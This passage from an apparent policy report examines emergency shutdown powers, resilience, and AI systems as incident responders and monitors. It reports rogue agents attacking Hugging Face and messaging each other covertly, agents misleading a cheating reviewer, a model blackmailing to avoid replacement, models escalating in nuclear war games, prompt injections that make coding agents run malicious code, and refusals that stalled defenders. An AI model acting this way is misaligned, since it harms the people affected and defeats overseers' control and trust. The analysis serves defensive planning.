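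ERCOT could not simply use this power against an AI system. The law exists to protect the electricity supply. The Austin Chronicle noted that the law does not define an emergency, leaving ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to set the thresholds. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reported that the regulator expected to write the detailed rules throughout 2026.

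Data Center Frontier also reports that ERCOT must give 24 hours' notice and may tell a data centre to switch to its own generators. Both provisions make sense in a power shortage, but in an AI emergency a day's notice could give an agent time to leave the data centre, and generators would keep its computers running. The remote switches would still be useful if legislators authorised someone to use them in an AI emergency.

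British politicians have proposed a power designed for AI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the version that the House of Commons debated on 16 June. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

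- something has compromised an important network or information system;
- an AI system in a data centre caused this or contributed to it; and
- the result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.

Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. The minister would have to report any order to Parliament within seven days of giving it. If the minister stepped in because an operator was breaking these rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation. A data centre could not restart until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

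The amendment covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so it might not reach an unreleased model like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Like Australia's cyber arrangements, it might also miss a chatbot that helped someone design a biological weapon. The amendment would only allow the government to create the power later, through regulations.

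*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords were calling for a similar power by September. Its headline refers to another weakness, which is that British companies rely heavily on foreign technology. A British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Virginia, and shutting it down might cut off British hospitals that depend on it.

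The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the government introduced its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the government would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Inspection could help officials decide when a shutdown was necessary, but officials would need a separate power to order one.

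In many other places, the authority to shut down a dangerous system is uncertain. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson 2026), points out that American emergency services may have clear authority to cut power to a burning building, but that cutting power to a building that might be the source of a harmful AI agent would be much more complicated. According to Open Forum, Australia's law on protecting critical infrastructure does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk.

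Even responders with the authority to shut down a dangerous AI may not know which machines to switch off. One data centre can run systems for many customers, and Jackson says the centre's design makes it hard to pick out one customer's misbehaving AI. Unless operators and emergency services have prepared together, finding the right machines could take too long to help.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

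Supporters of automatic cut-offs for AI often point to stock markets, where trading stops after a steep fall. China introduced such a rule on 4 January 2016 and suspended it on 7 January. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of the country's markets.

Under the rule, a 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it hit the 5% limit at 9:42, twelve minutes after opening, and the 7% limit at around 10:00, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016). By then, shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of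 Finland.

Critics blamed what economists call the magnet effect. As prices approach a limit, traders fear they will soon be unable to sell, so they sell immediately and push prices towards the limit faster. Suppose a trader wants to sell some shares this week and the market is already down 4%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that trading will stop for the day, and that a stop would cost her another 4% by the time she could sell. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 2%, so she will accept a 1% discount to sell now. If thousands of traders reason the same way, their selling could cause the halt they feared.

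The 15-minute pause made this worse, because traders knew a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together.

Investors had another reason to sell besides the breaker. China had banned large shareholders from selling since the crash of July 2015, and the ban was due to expire on 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that some analysts expected sales of more than 1 trillion yuan to follow. The market regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the fall but admitted that it had done more harm than good.

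Later research has not settled how much the magnet effect contributed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to greater volatility. Other economists found no sign that reaching the first limit made the second more likely. American exchanges use wider limits of 7%, 13% and 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market did not reach the second limit on any of those days, which suggests that a breaker can work if its limits are far enough apart.

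China's experience suggests that accidents and deliberate attacks are not always easy to separate. The traders changed their behaviour because they knew where the breaker would trip, even though they were not trying to defeat it. AI agents that expected a network to close at a certain level of traffic might likewise rush to finish their work and push traffic over the limit. Designers could reduce this risk by testing breakers on simulated agents that know the rules, and by saving each agent's work so that it loses little in a pause.

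The pause in China also did not remove the reasons for selling, and trading resumed after 15 minutes whether or not anything had changed. The decision to restart an AI system should depend on what investigators find, not only on how much time has passed.

### Keeping essential services running

Suppose a government cuts most data connections in one region for three days while responders search for an agent. Essential services would need several kinds of preparation:

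- Backup communications. Ambulance crews and officials need radios or satellite phones that do not depend on the closed network, and a printed list of whom to call. Jackson notes that people often cite failed communications as a root cause when the response to a major disaster goes badly.
- Manual operation. Workers at a water plant have to be able to read the gauges and open the valves by hand. Jackson recommends keeping manual or older methods available even where AI is more efficient. Staff also have to practise them.
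- Faster software repair. If the agent got in through a software flaw, organisations need to fix it before they reconnect, so slow repairs would prolong the shutdown.
- Food and medicine. Shops and pharmacies order their stock by computer, so the region needs reserves and a way to distribute them without electronic orders.
- Power. Hospitals need generators and enough fuel for the whole shutdown. Gruetzemacher also warns that cold regions could be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter.
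- Continuity of government. Officials need named deputies, somewhere to meet and a lawful way to issue orders on paper. Courts and legislatures have to keep working too, so that someone can challenge the shutdown or end it.

A software fix can take longer to install than to write. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The company withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

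If someone used AI to make a virus and released it, switching off the AI would not slow the outbreak. Disease surveillance, such as regular tests of sewage and hospital patients, could reveal an unfamiliar virus before it had spread widely. Jackson argues that a country must also be able to get through the first phase of such a pandemic, before vaccines or other measures are ready. COVID-19 showed how difficult that is, and he thinks it may be even harder in future.

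A more precise shutdown would reduce the need for these reserves. Jackson wants data centres to be able to trace and isolate one customer's AI system, so that responders do not have to disconnect the others. He also suggests that customers share information, because a misbehaving system may slow down others that use the same computers.

### How resilience makes a shutdown credible

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will hesitate to order a drastic shutdown if they expect it to kill people or wreck the economy. Better backups reduce that harm. Under the rule for deciding when to act, a one-day shutdown that costs $2 billion is justified once the chance that the threat is real reaches 4%. If backups halved the cost, the government could act at 2%, perhaps hours earlier.

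He also claims that resilience could deter a hostile AI system. A system planning to take control would have to consider whether people would really cut off its power. It might not believe the threat if it knew that hospitals would fail within hours, but it would have more reason to if the country could manage without power for a week.

The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. Leaders weigh the harm their orders will cause, so they can more easily approve a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary if it does less harm. Deterrence works only if the AI system understands the threat, believes it and has something to lose. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway. A credible threat could also encourage a hostile system to hide for longer or act sooner, much as China's traders rushed to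 sell before the market closed.

### Objections to relying on resilience

The first objection is cost. Suppose a government spends $300 million a year on backups that would save $1 billion in a one-day shutdown. If it expected to order one such shutdown every 20 years, the saving would average only $50 million a year. The spending would make sense only if the backups also helped in storms, ordinary cyber attacks and power cuts, or prevented a much larger loss. Many would help in those emergencies, which is a good reason to start with radios and generators and leave equipment useful only against AI until later.

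Companies may also spend too little, because each one remains exposed to the failures of others. A bank that protects its own systems can still lose power if its electricity supplier fails. Jackson says businesses faced the same weakest-link problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggests that they cooperate or that governments take the lead. He also argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because a country that adopts AI later but suffers fewer costly incidents might gain more from it over time. He supports this with hypothetical futures rather than measured returns.

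Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is more politically achievable than slowing AI development, but he reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* gives another reason for doubt. In that study, 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the study went on. However, the study covered AI policy in general and took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have made governments more willing to spend.

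A second objection is that an adaptive opponent would find a way around any fixed defence. It might attack the backup radios first, or persuade an engineer to restore the power. Gruetzemacher replies that defenders do not need to be cleverer than the AI system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission. Power stations could have physical off switches that nobody can bypass over a network, and could require two people on site for a restart. The AI system would then have to use less reliable methods, such as deceiving people, which give defenders more chances to notice.

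The reply is plausible for individual devices but much less certain for a whole society. Gruetzemacher says that experts would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and that many protections would achieve little unless countries adopted them widely. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a related RAND paper that is optimistic about containing a superintelligent system. It points out that the same defences would also work against a company or hostile state that used such a system to seize power. But that benefit does not make success likely, and nobody has tested these defences against such an opponent.

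Resilience is also hard to measure, because a country may not discover that a backup has failed until it needs it. The evaluations from 2025 and 2026 rely mostly on expert judgement. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyber attack by rogue AI agents. Participants stressed the need for resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. Their advice suggests what decision-makers would want, but the exercises did not test whether any hospital or power station could cope.

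Parts of the system are easier to test. An inspector can disconnect a hospital from the grid and time how long its generators last, or ask a water company to run a plant by hand for a day. Governments could set targets for repairing software and record how often organisations meet them. These tests would not show how a country would cope if everything failed at once, and governments may keep the most important results secret. Gruetzemacher says it is unclear to the public whether American plans could withstand a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

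## AI systems as responders

Generators and manual valves can keep essential services running during an AI emergency, but someone still has to find the fault, repair it and check that it is gone. AI systems can already do parts of that work, and they do some parts much faster than people.

### Which tasks AI can take on

| Task | What an AI system can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Find a flaw, prove that an attacker could use it and draft a fix | Whether to install the fix, and when to tell the public |
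| Reading logs | Reconstruct what an intruder did from thousands of records | Whom to notify and what to disconnect |
| Forecasting | Estimate how an incident might develop | How much risk to accept |
| Detecting outbreaks | Flag unusual reports of illness | Whether to declare an emergency |
| Correcting faulty models | Try many training methods and compare the results | What counts as good behaviour, and whether to release the model |

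The evidence is strongest for software, because engineers can run a repaired program and see whether the attack still works. Patch the Planet is a programme that repairs open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse). According to OpenAI, AI models search for flaws, and human engineers then check the findings and work on fixes with the volunteers who maintain each project.

Software has helped detect at least one major outbreak. On 31 December 2019, the day the World Health Organization learned of unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan, the Canadian company BlueDot warned its customers about them. BlueDot's software scans news reports in many languages, and its epidemiologists check alerts before they go out. The warning did not stop COVID-19, because governments still had to decide how to respond.

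Forecasting is harder to test. An AI system could build a good record of forecasting elections or inflation, but nobody could tell from that record how well it would predict the spread of an escaped AI agent, because there are no past cases to learn from. Officials could still use its forecasts to compare options.

### The case for building protective tools first

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that people can partly choose the order in which AI applications arrive, and should speed up the ones that reduce existential risk. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation, and sort the useful applications into three groups:

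- tools that help people understand a situation, such as an assistant that keeps leaders informed during a fast-moving crisis;
- tools that help people cooperate, such as automated negotiation between countries or AI companies; and
- tools aimed at a particular risk, such as automated safety research or better information security.

The argument depends on timing. If AI automates safety research early enough relative to research that makes models more capable, safety methods might keep up with more complex systems. If capabilities were growing quickly, a delay of a few months might matter a great deal. Funders and developers could get a tool built sooner by collecting the data it needs, building tests for it or giving it more computing power.

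Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader version of this argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", with the "d" standing mainly for "defensive". He would favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, instead of slowing down or speeding up all technology. He also wants the defences to be decentralised, because a single powerful defender could become a threat itself.

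Many tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds software flaws is equally useful to both, whereas a program that detects disease outbreaks gives an attacker very little. The case for speeding up outbreak detection is therefore simpler. Flaw-finding tools protect people only if defenders get them first and repair the flaws they find before attackers have similar tools.

Another objection is that companies will build profitable tools anyway, so extra effort would change little. This is probably true of commercial cybersecurity, but it is less true of a tool for checking compliance with an AI treaty, which has few customers until a treaty exists.

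### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a two-year competition to find out whether AI could repair software without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

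- The systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.
- They repaired 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found.
- They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of them.
- A repair took 45 minutes on average.

Some news reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63.

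DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a successful proof of a flaw and a successful repair as separate tasks, so dealing with one flaw took at least two. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted and real, that they repaired. The cost per flaw is this high partly because seven teams were working on the same flaws. It excludes the cost of building the systems and the time maintainers need to check a repair.

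The final's figures combine the results of seven systems, so they do not show that one system could do all this. The final also took place in a closed environment, where a bad repair could not disrupt a bank. The systems did much worse on real flaws in C, a language common in operating systems. CyberScoop reports that the teams repaired none of the six, and that all 11 of their repairs to real flaws were in Java programs.

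DARPA then paid the finalists to use their systems on software that people rely on. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is better evidence of practical value than the final, though a flaw found in Linux still has to be fixed on every computer that runs it.

### The software flaws of October 2026

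The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. In August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in it, during an audit funded by OpenAI. Google's security company Wiz later found the same flaws independently, also with AI. An attacker could use them to take over a web server without a password (The Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026).

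PHP's developers kept the flaws secret while they prepared a fix. On 20 October Calif accidentally published a video of an attack, and the developers released their fix the next day, a day earlier than planned, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. American agencies told organisations to install it or disconnect. Government websites went offline in several countries, including Britain, Finland and Japan.

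Adam and Volz (2026) report in *What is PHP?* that, as of the afternoon of 22 October, a security company monitoring the flaws knew of no successful attack. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Supporters of defensive acceleration hope for that outcome, but nobody can rule out an earlier attack that left no trace. Attackers were certainly trying by that afternoon. In *Black October*, Sundararajan cites a claim by the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, that attempts rose from thousands before the leak to millions.

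AI made the search faster but did not remove the delays that followed. Two months passed between Calif's discovery and the fix. PHP's developers had known about the problem since at least 2024 but had stalled because each proposed repair had drawbacks. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, called this a "structural failure" of decision-making and resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). The official fix also left out older versions of PHP, so volunteers had to repair those.

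Other projects have the same problem. By June 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and their maintainers had repaired 97, about 6%. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* warns that finding more flaws will not make software safer if maintainers cannot handle the reports. Maintainers also have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

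Releasing a fix creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A hospital that takes a month to install a fix could be less safe during that month than it was before the fix was released.

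So far, attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. The global list of software flaws gained more than 84,000 entries in 2026 by November, compared with about 45,000 in all of 2025. Over the same periods, the number of flaws that US officials confirmed attackers had used rose only from 245 to 283. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) cautions that evidence of an attack often appears months later.

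### Can AI repair a faulty model?

After a control incident, developers may need to retrain a model so that it stops misbehaving. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested how much of that work AI could do. The researchers chose ten known faults, such as deception, seeking power and obeying commands hidden in a document. For each fault, they had five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on a small model.

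1. The agents read a survey of earlier research and the results so far.
2. Each agent proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the result, and the agents try again, for up to 48 hours.

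The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closes on several tests. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean so that an agent could not succeed by improving its results on only some of them. If one method closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests and another closes 80%, 40% and 0%, both average 40%, but the geometric mean is 40% for the first and zero for the second.

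For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

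That comparison favours the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept this and suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to what an emergency would require, because developers might have to correct a model stronger than any they trust. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

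Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods they reported came from this cheating. However, the agents and the model that checked for cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the check may have missed tricks that the model does not recognise as cheating.

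The experiment covered faults that people already know how to measure. Nobody had a test ready for agents that leave each other messages on an internal service, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack, so automated researchers would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs last after extensive further training on other tasks.

Research is riskier to automate when there is no clear test of its results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. Automated research could then contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would release a faulty model believing they had fixed it. In an emergency, they would have even less time to find the errors.

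### Safety filters and access for defenders

Developers train their public models to refuse requests that could help a hacker, or use filters to block such requests. These safeguards also stop some defenders, because a request to analyse malicious code for a victim looks much like a request to improve it for an attacker.

In July 2026, Hugging Face could not get leading American models to analyse the data from an intrusion into its systems, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. OpenAI then let Hugging Face into its programme for trusted defenders.

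In October, AI models again refused to help defenders during an attack, this time at OpenCode, which makes a programming tool. Attackers got into an old system and exposed the AI service keys that 1.4% of OpenCode's paid-service users had stored. Some users found hundreds of dollars of charges on their accounts. OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raad, said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours, while the models his team was using refused to process the malicious code. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that the problem ended when OpenCode got access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme with fewer restrictions for verified defenders. The filters slowed the investigation, but there is no evidence that they caused the breach.

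OpenAI launched its Daybreak initiative in May 2026 with several levels of access. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that verified defenders could use a model to analyse malicious code and test repairs, while a more permissive model for authorised attacks on a client's systems was available only as a preview. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partner organisations. Such programmes suit large security teams that apply early, but a small hospital may not learn that it needs access until someone has broken into its systems. These programmes also let developers decide which organisations can defend themselves well.

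In an opinion piece in Mint, Yale law students Dagher and Xiao propose an emergency line for American victims of an attack. A victim who called would get monitored access to a model without the usual filters for a limited time, such as 72 hours. They point out that OpenCode had applied to OpenAI for access before the attack and received it during the attack only by coincidence.

The obvious danger is an attacker who pretends to be a victim. Dagher and Xiao suggest that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could check callers, because nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. They add that lying to a federal agency is a crime, but that would not deter a gang abroad. A company like OpenCode may also not use the scanning service, and an intruder who controlled a real victim's accounts could make the call from them.

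The line would be safer if access were narrower at first. A caller could get a model's help with reading logs and explaining malicious code within minutes, but a person would have to check the caller's identity before the model could be asked to write an attack. Organisations could also register in advance and name the people who may call. A government would need some staff for this, and developers would need to do some monitoring, but refusing to help could leave defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model and use that instead.

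### When responders share the fault

An AI responder may have the same weakness as the system it is supposed to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards offered to help by providing access to its own models. If an agent misbehaves because of something in its training, a responder built on the same model might not flag the behaviour as wrong.

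Using a different developer's model helps, but not always. The AI Now Institute, a research group, hid instructions in the files of an open-source project and asked coding agents to check it for security problems. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that the same attack, unchanged, made agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run malicious code across four models when the agents were in a mode that approves their own commands. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

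Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of incidents, and an incident escapes only if all three miss it.

- If their errors are independent, they miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of incidents.
- If 4% of incidents fool all three for the same reason, they miss at least 4%, or 40 times as many.

Adding a fourth similar model would hardly change the second figure. A simple program that counts network connections might help more, though it is much less capable, because hidden instructions cannot influence it.

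An AI responder can also be compromised. If one with wide access had been running on the part of OpenAI's research network that the agents took over in July, the agents might have gained that access too.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several models from different developers | An error that only one model makes | More computing, and up to three times as many false alarms if any of three models can raise one |
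| Narrow permissions | A faulty or captured responder doing great damage | The responder may lack the access it needs in an unusual emergency |
| Human approval | An irreversible mistake | Delay, and tired people may approve too readily |
| Separate communications | An agent reading or changing the responders' messages | A second network that staff must maintain and practise using |

Human approval is the hardest of these to reconcile with a fast response. If an agent moves to a new server every two minutes and approval takes ten, the agent reaches five more servers before the responder can act. People could avoid this delay by approving in advance some actions that staff can easily reverse, such as suspending an account for an hour. A person would still need to decide at the time whether to delete data or shut down a hospital's network.

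### Whether AI systems should raise the alarm

Some researchers would go further and have AI systems report dangers without being asked. An agent often sees what other agents are doing long before a person reads the logs. One clear report to the right engineer might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents rarely considered telling a person.

An agent would need a channel for reports, such as a tool that messages the staff on call. It would also need a reason to use the channel, which developers can supply in training by making reports part of every task. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to report rogue behaviour by themselves or other AI systems to the people they answer to.

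In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris suggest that developers could offer an AI system something it wants, such as money to spend on its own goals, in return for revealing that those goals differ from the developers'. This might work with a system that expects to fail if it tries to take control. But the system would have to trust people to keep their side of the deal, and people would have to verify that it had told them everything.

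Reports from AI systems can be false, like the tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. An attacker could also plant fake evidence to make honest agents report a nonexistent danger and cause a shutdown. If developers rewarded every report, agents might learn to invent problems or even cause them.

These are good reasons to send reports to a team inside the company first, and to check them against logs before anyone takes drastic action. Anthropic's constitution similarly tells its models to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders for now, because their judgement is not yet good enough. But managers can ignore internal reports, as when OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert in June. A copy of each serious report could go to an external auditor, who could ask what the company had done but would not act on the report alone.

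An absence of reports from AI agents would be weak evidence of safety, because the most dangerous agents have the most reason to stay silent, and copies of one model may all stay silent together. Developers can at least measure how ordinary agents behave. In some tests, they could plant a fake message board with messages from agents planning to break the rules, and count how many of the tested agents report it. Tests without a planted danger would show how often agents raise false alarms. Agents might behave better when they recognise a test, so a good score would justify adding a reporting channel, but not removing any other monitors.

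## Whether the response would hold under pressure

A joint response can seem sound when it is planned and still fail in an emergency. People misjudge situations when they are short of time, AI systems may behave differently in a crisis than they did in tests, and companies and governments may abandon commitments that have become expensive. Hundreds of experiments have studied how people work with AI. Researchers know much less about how AI systems behave in a crisis, and the evidence on whether companies keep their commitments comes mostly from 2026.

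### How well people decide with AI

Pairing a person with an AI system does not always produce better decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems did separately and together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two was better alone.

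Results were worse when people had to choose between fixed options, as a responder does when deciding whether to disconnect a server. On these tasks, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks such as writing, they scored 0.19 higher, though that gain could be due to chance.

The outcome also depended on who was better at the task to begin with. One group of researchers gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks:

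| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. This is a problem for incident response, because AI systems are most useful for work that people do badly or slowly, such as reading thousands of log entries. An engineer who checks that work may misjudge when to trust the AI.

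Newer models have not removed the problem. The same three researchers covered 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, so the figures may contain errors. Encouragingly, teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments may explain this.

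Neither analysis separates urgent decisions from unhurried ones. A 2016 experiment suggests that urgency can make people rely too much on a machine. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. A staged fire with 26 volunteers is weak evidence about trained responders, who may be more sceptical of their tools.

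The experiments also leave out one of the main reasons to keep people in charge, which is that an AI responder in a control incident may share the fault of the agent it is pursuing. They measure accuracy with AI systems that make ordinary mistakes, and a person's check is worth more than those averages suggest when the fault is shared. So the results do not support handing the decision to AI, and are better evidence for dividing the work in advance, with AI sorting the alerts and people spending their time on the few decisions that are hard to reverse.

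### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how AI systems behave under extreme pressure by having them play against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers in a dispute over an issue such as territory or the survival of a regime.

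On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least this far. "Tactical" weapons are for use on the battlefield, and "strategic" strikes hit the other side's homeland.

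| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides across the 21 games, so 7% is a single case. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although it had already chosen extreme actions on those turns. The models never picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

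For emergency planning, the effect of deadlines matters more than the overall rates. In games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against other models. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it too cautious.

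There are several reasons not to infer real conduct from this. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. The models were also playing leaders with assigned personalities, in a game that had to have a winner. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* reports Payne's own view that no government is handing nuclear authority to machines, and quotes another researcher who doubts that models understand stakes as people do.

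A different method also gave much calmer results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose from fixed options in 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every question five times. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers on escalation, although the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. Each scenario was a single question with no opponent to provoke the model over many turns, which may explain much of the difference.

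Jensen and colleagues also tested pressure directly by adding sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was one possible response. Three of the eight models then threatened or used nuclear weapons more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and the other five did not change significantly. Because the researchers added both statements together, the increase could have come from the danger or from the suggestion of a nuclear strike.

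The models were also inconsistent, which is less dramatic but may matter more for a responder. All five answers to the same escalation question matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An AI system that advised disconnecting a hospital in one run and leaving it connected in the next would be little help to the person who had to decide.

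Threats to the model itself can also change its behaviour. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models working as a company's email assistant read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to give the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice.

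Developers could run a candidate responder through the same incident many times, varying whether it has ten minutes or ten hours to act and whether it is threatened with shutdown. If its behaviour changed sharply between runs, they would have reason to narrow its permissions before an emergency.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

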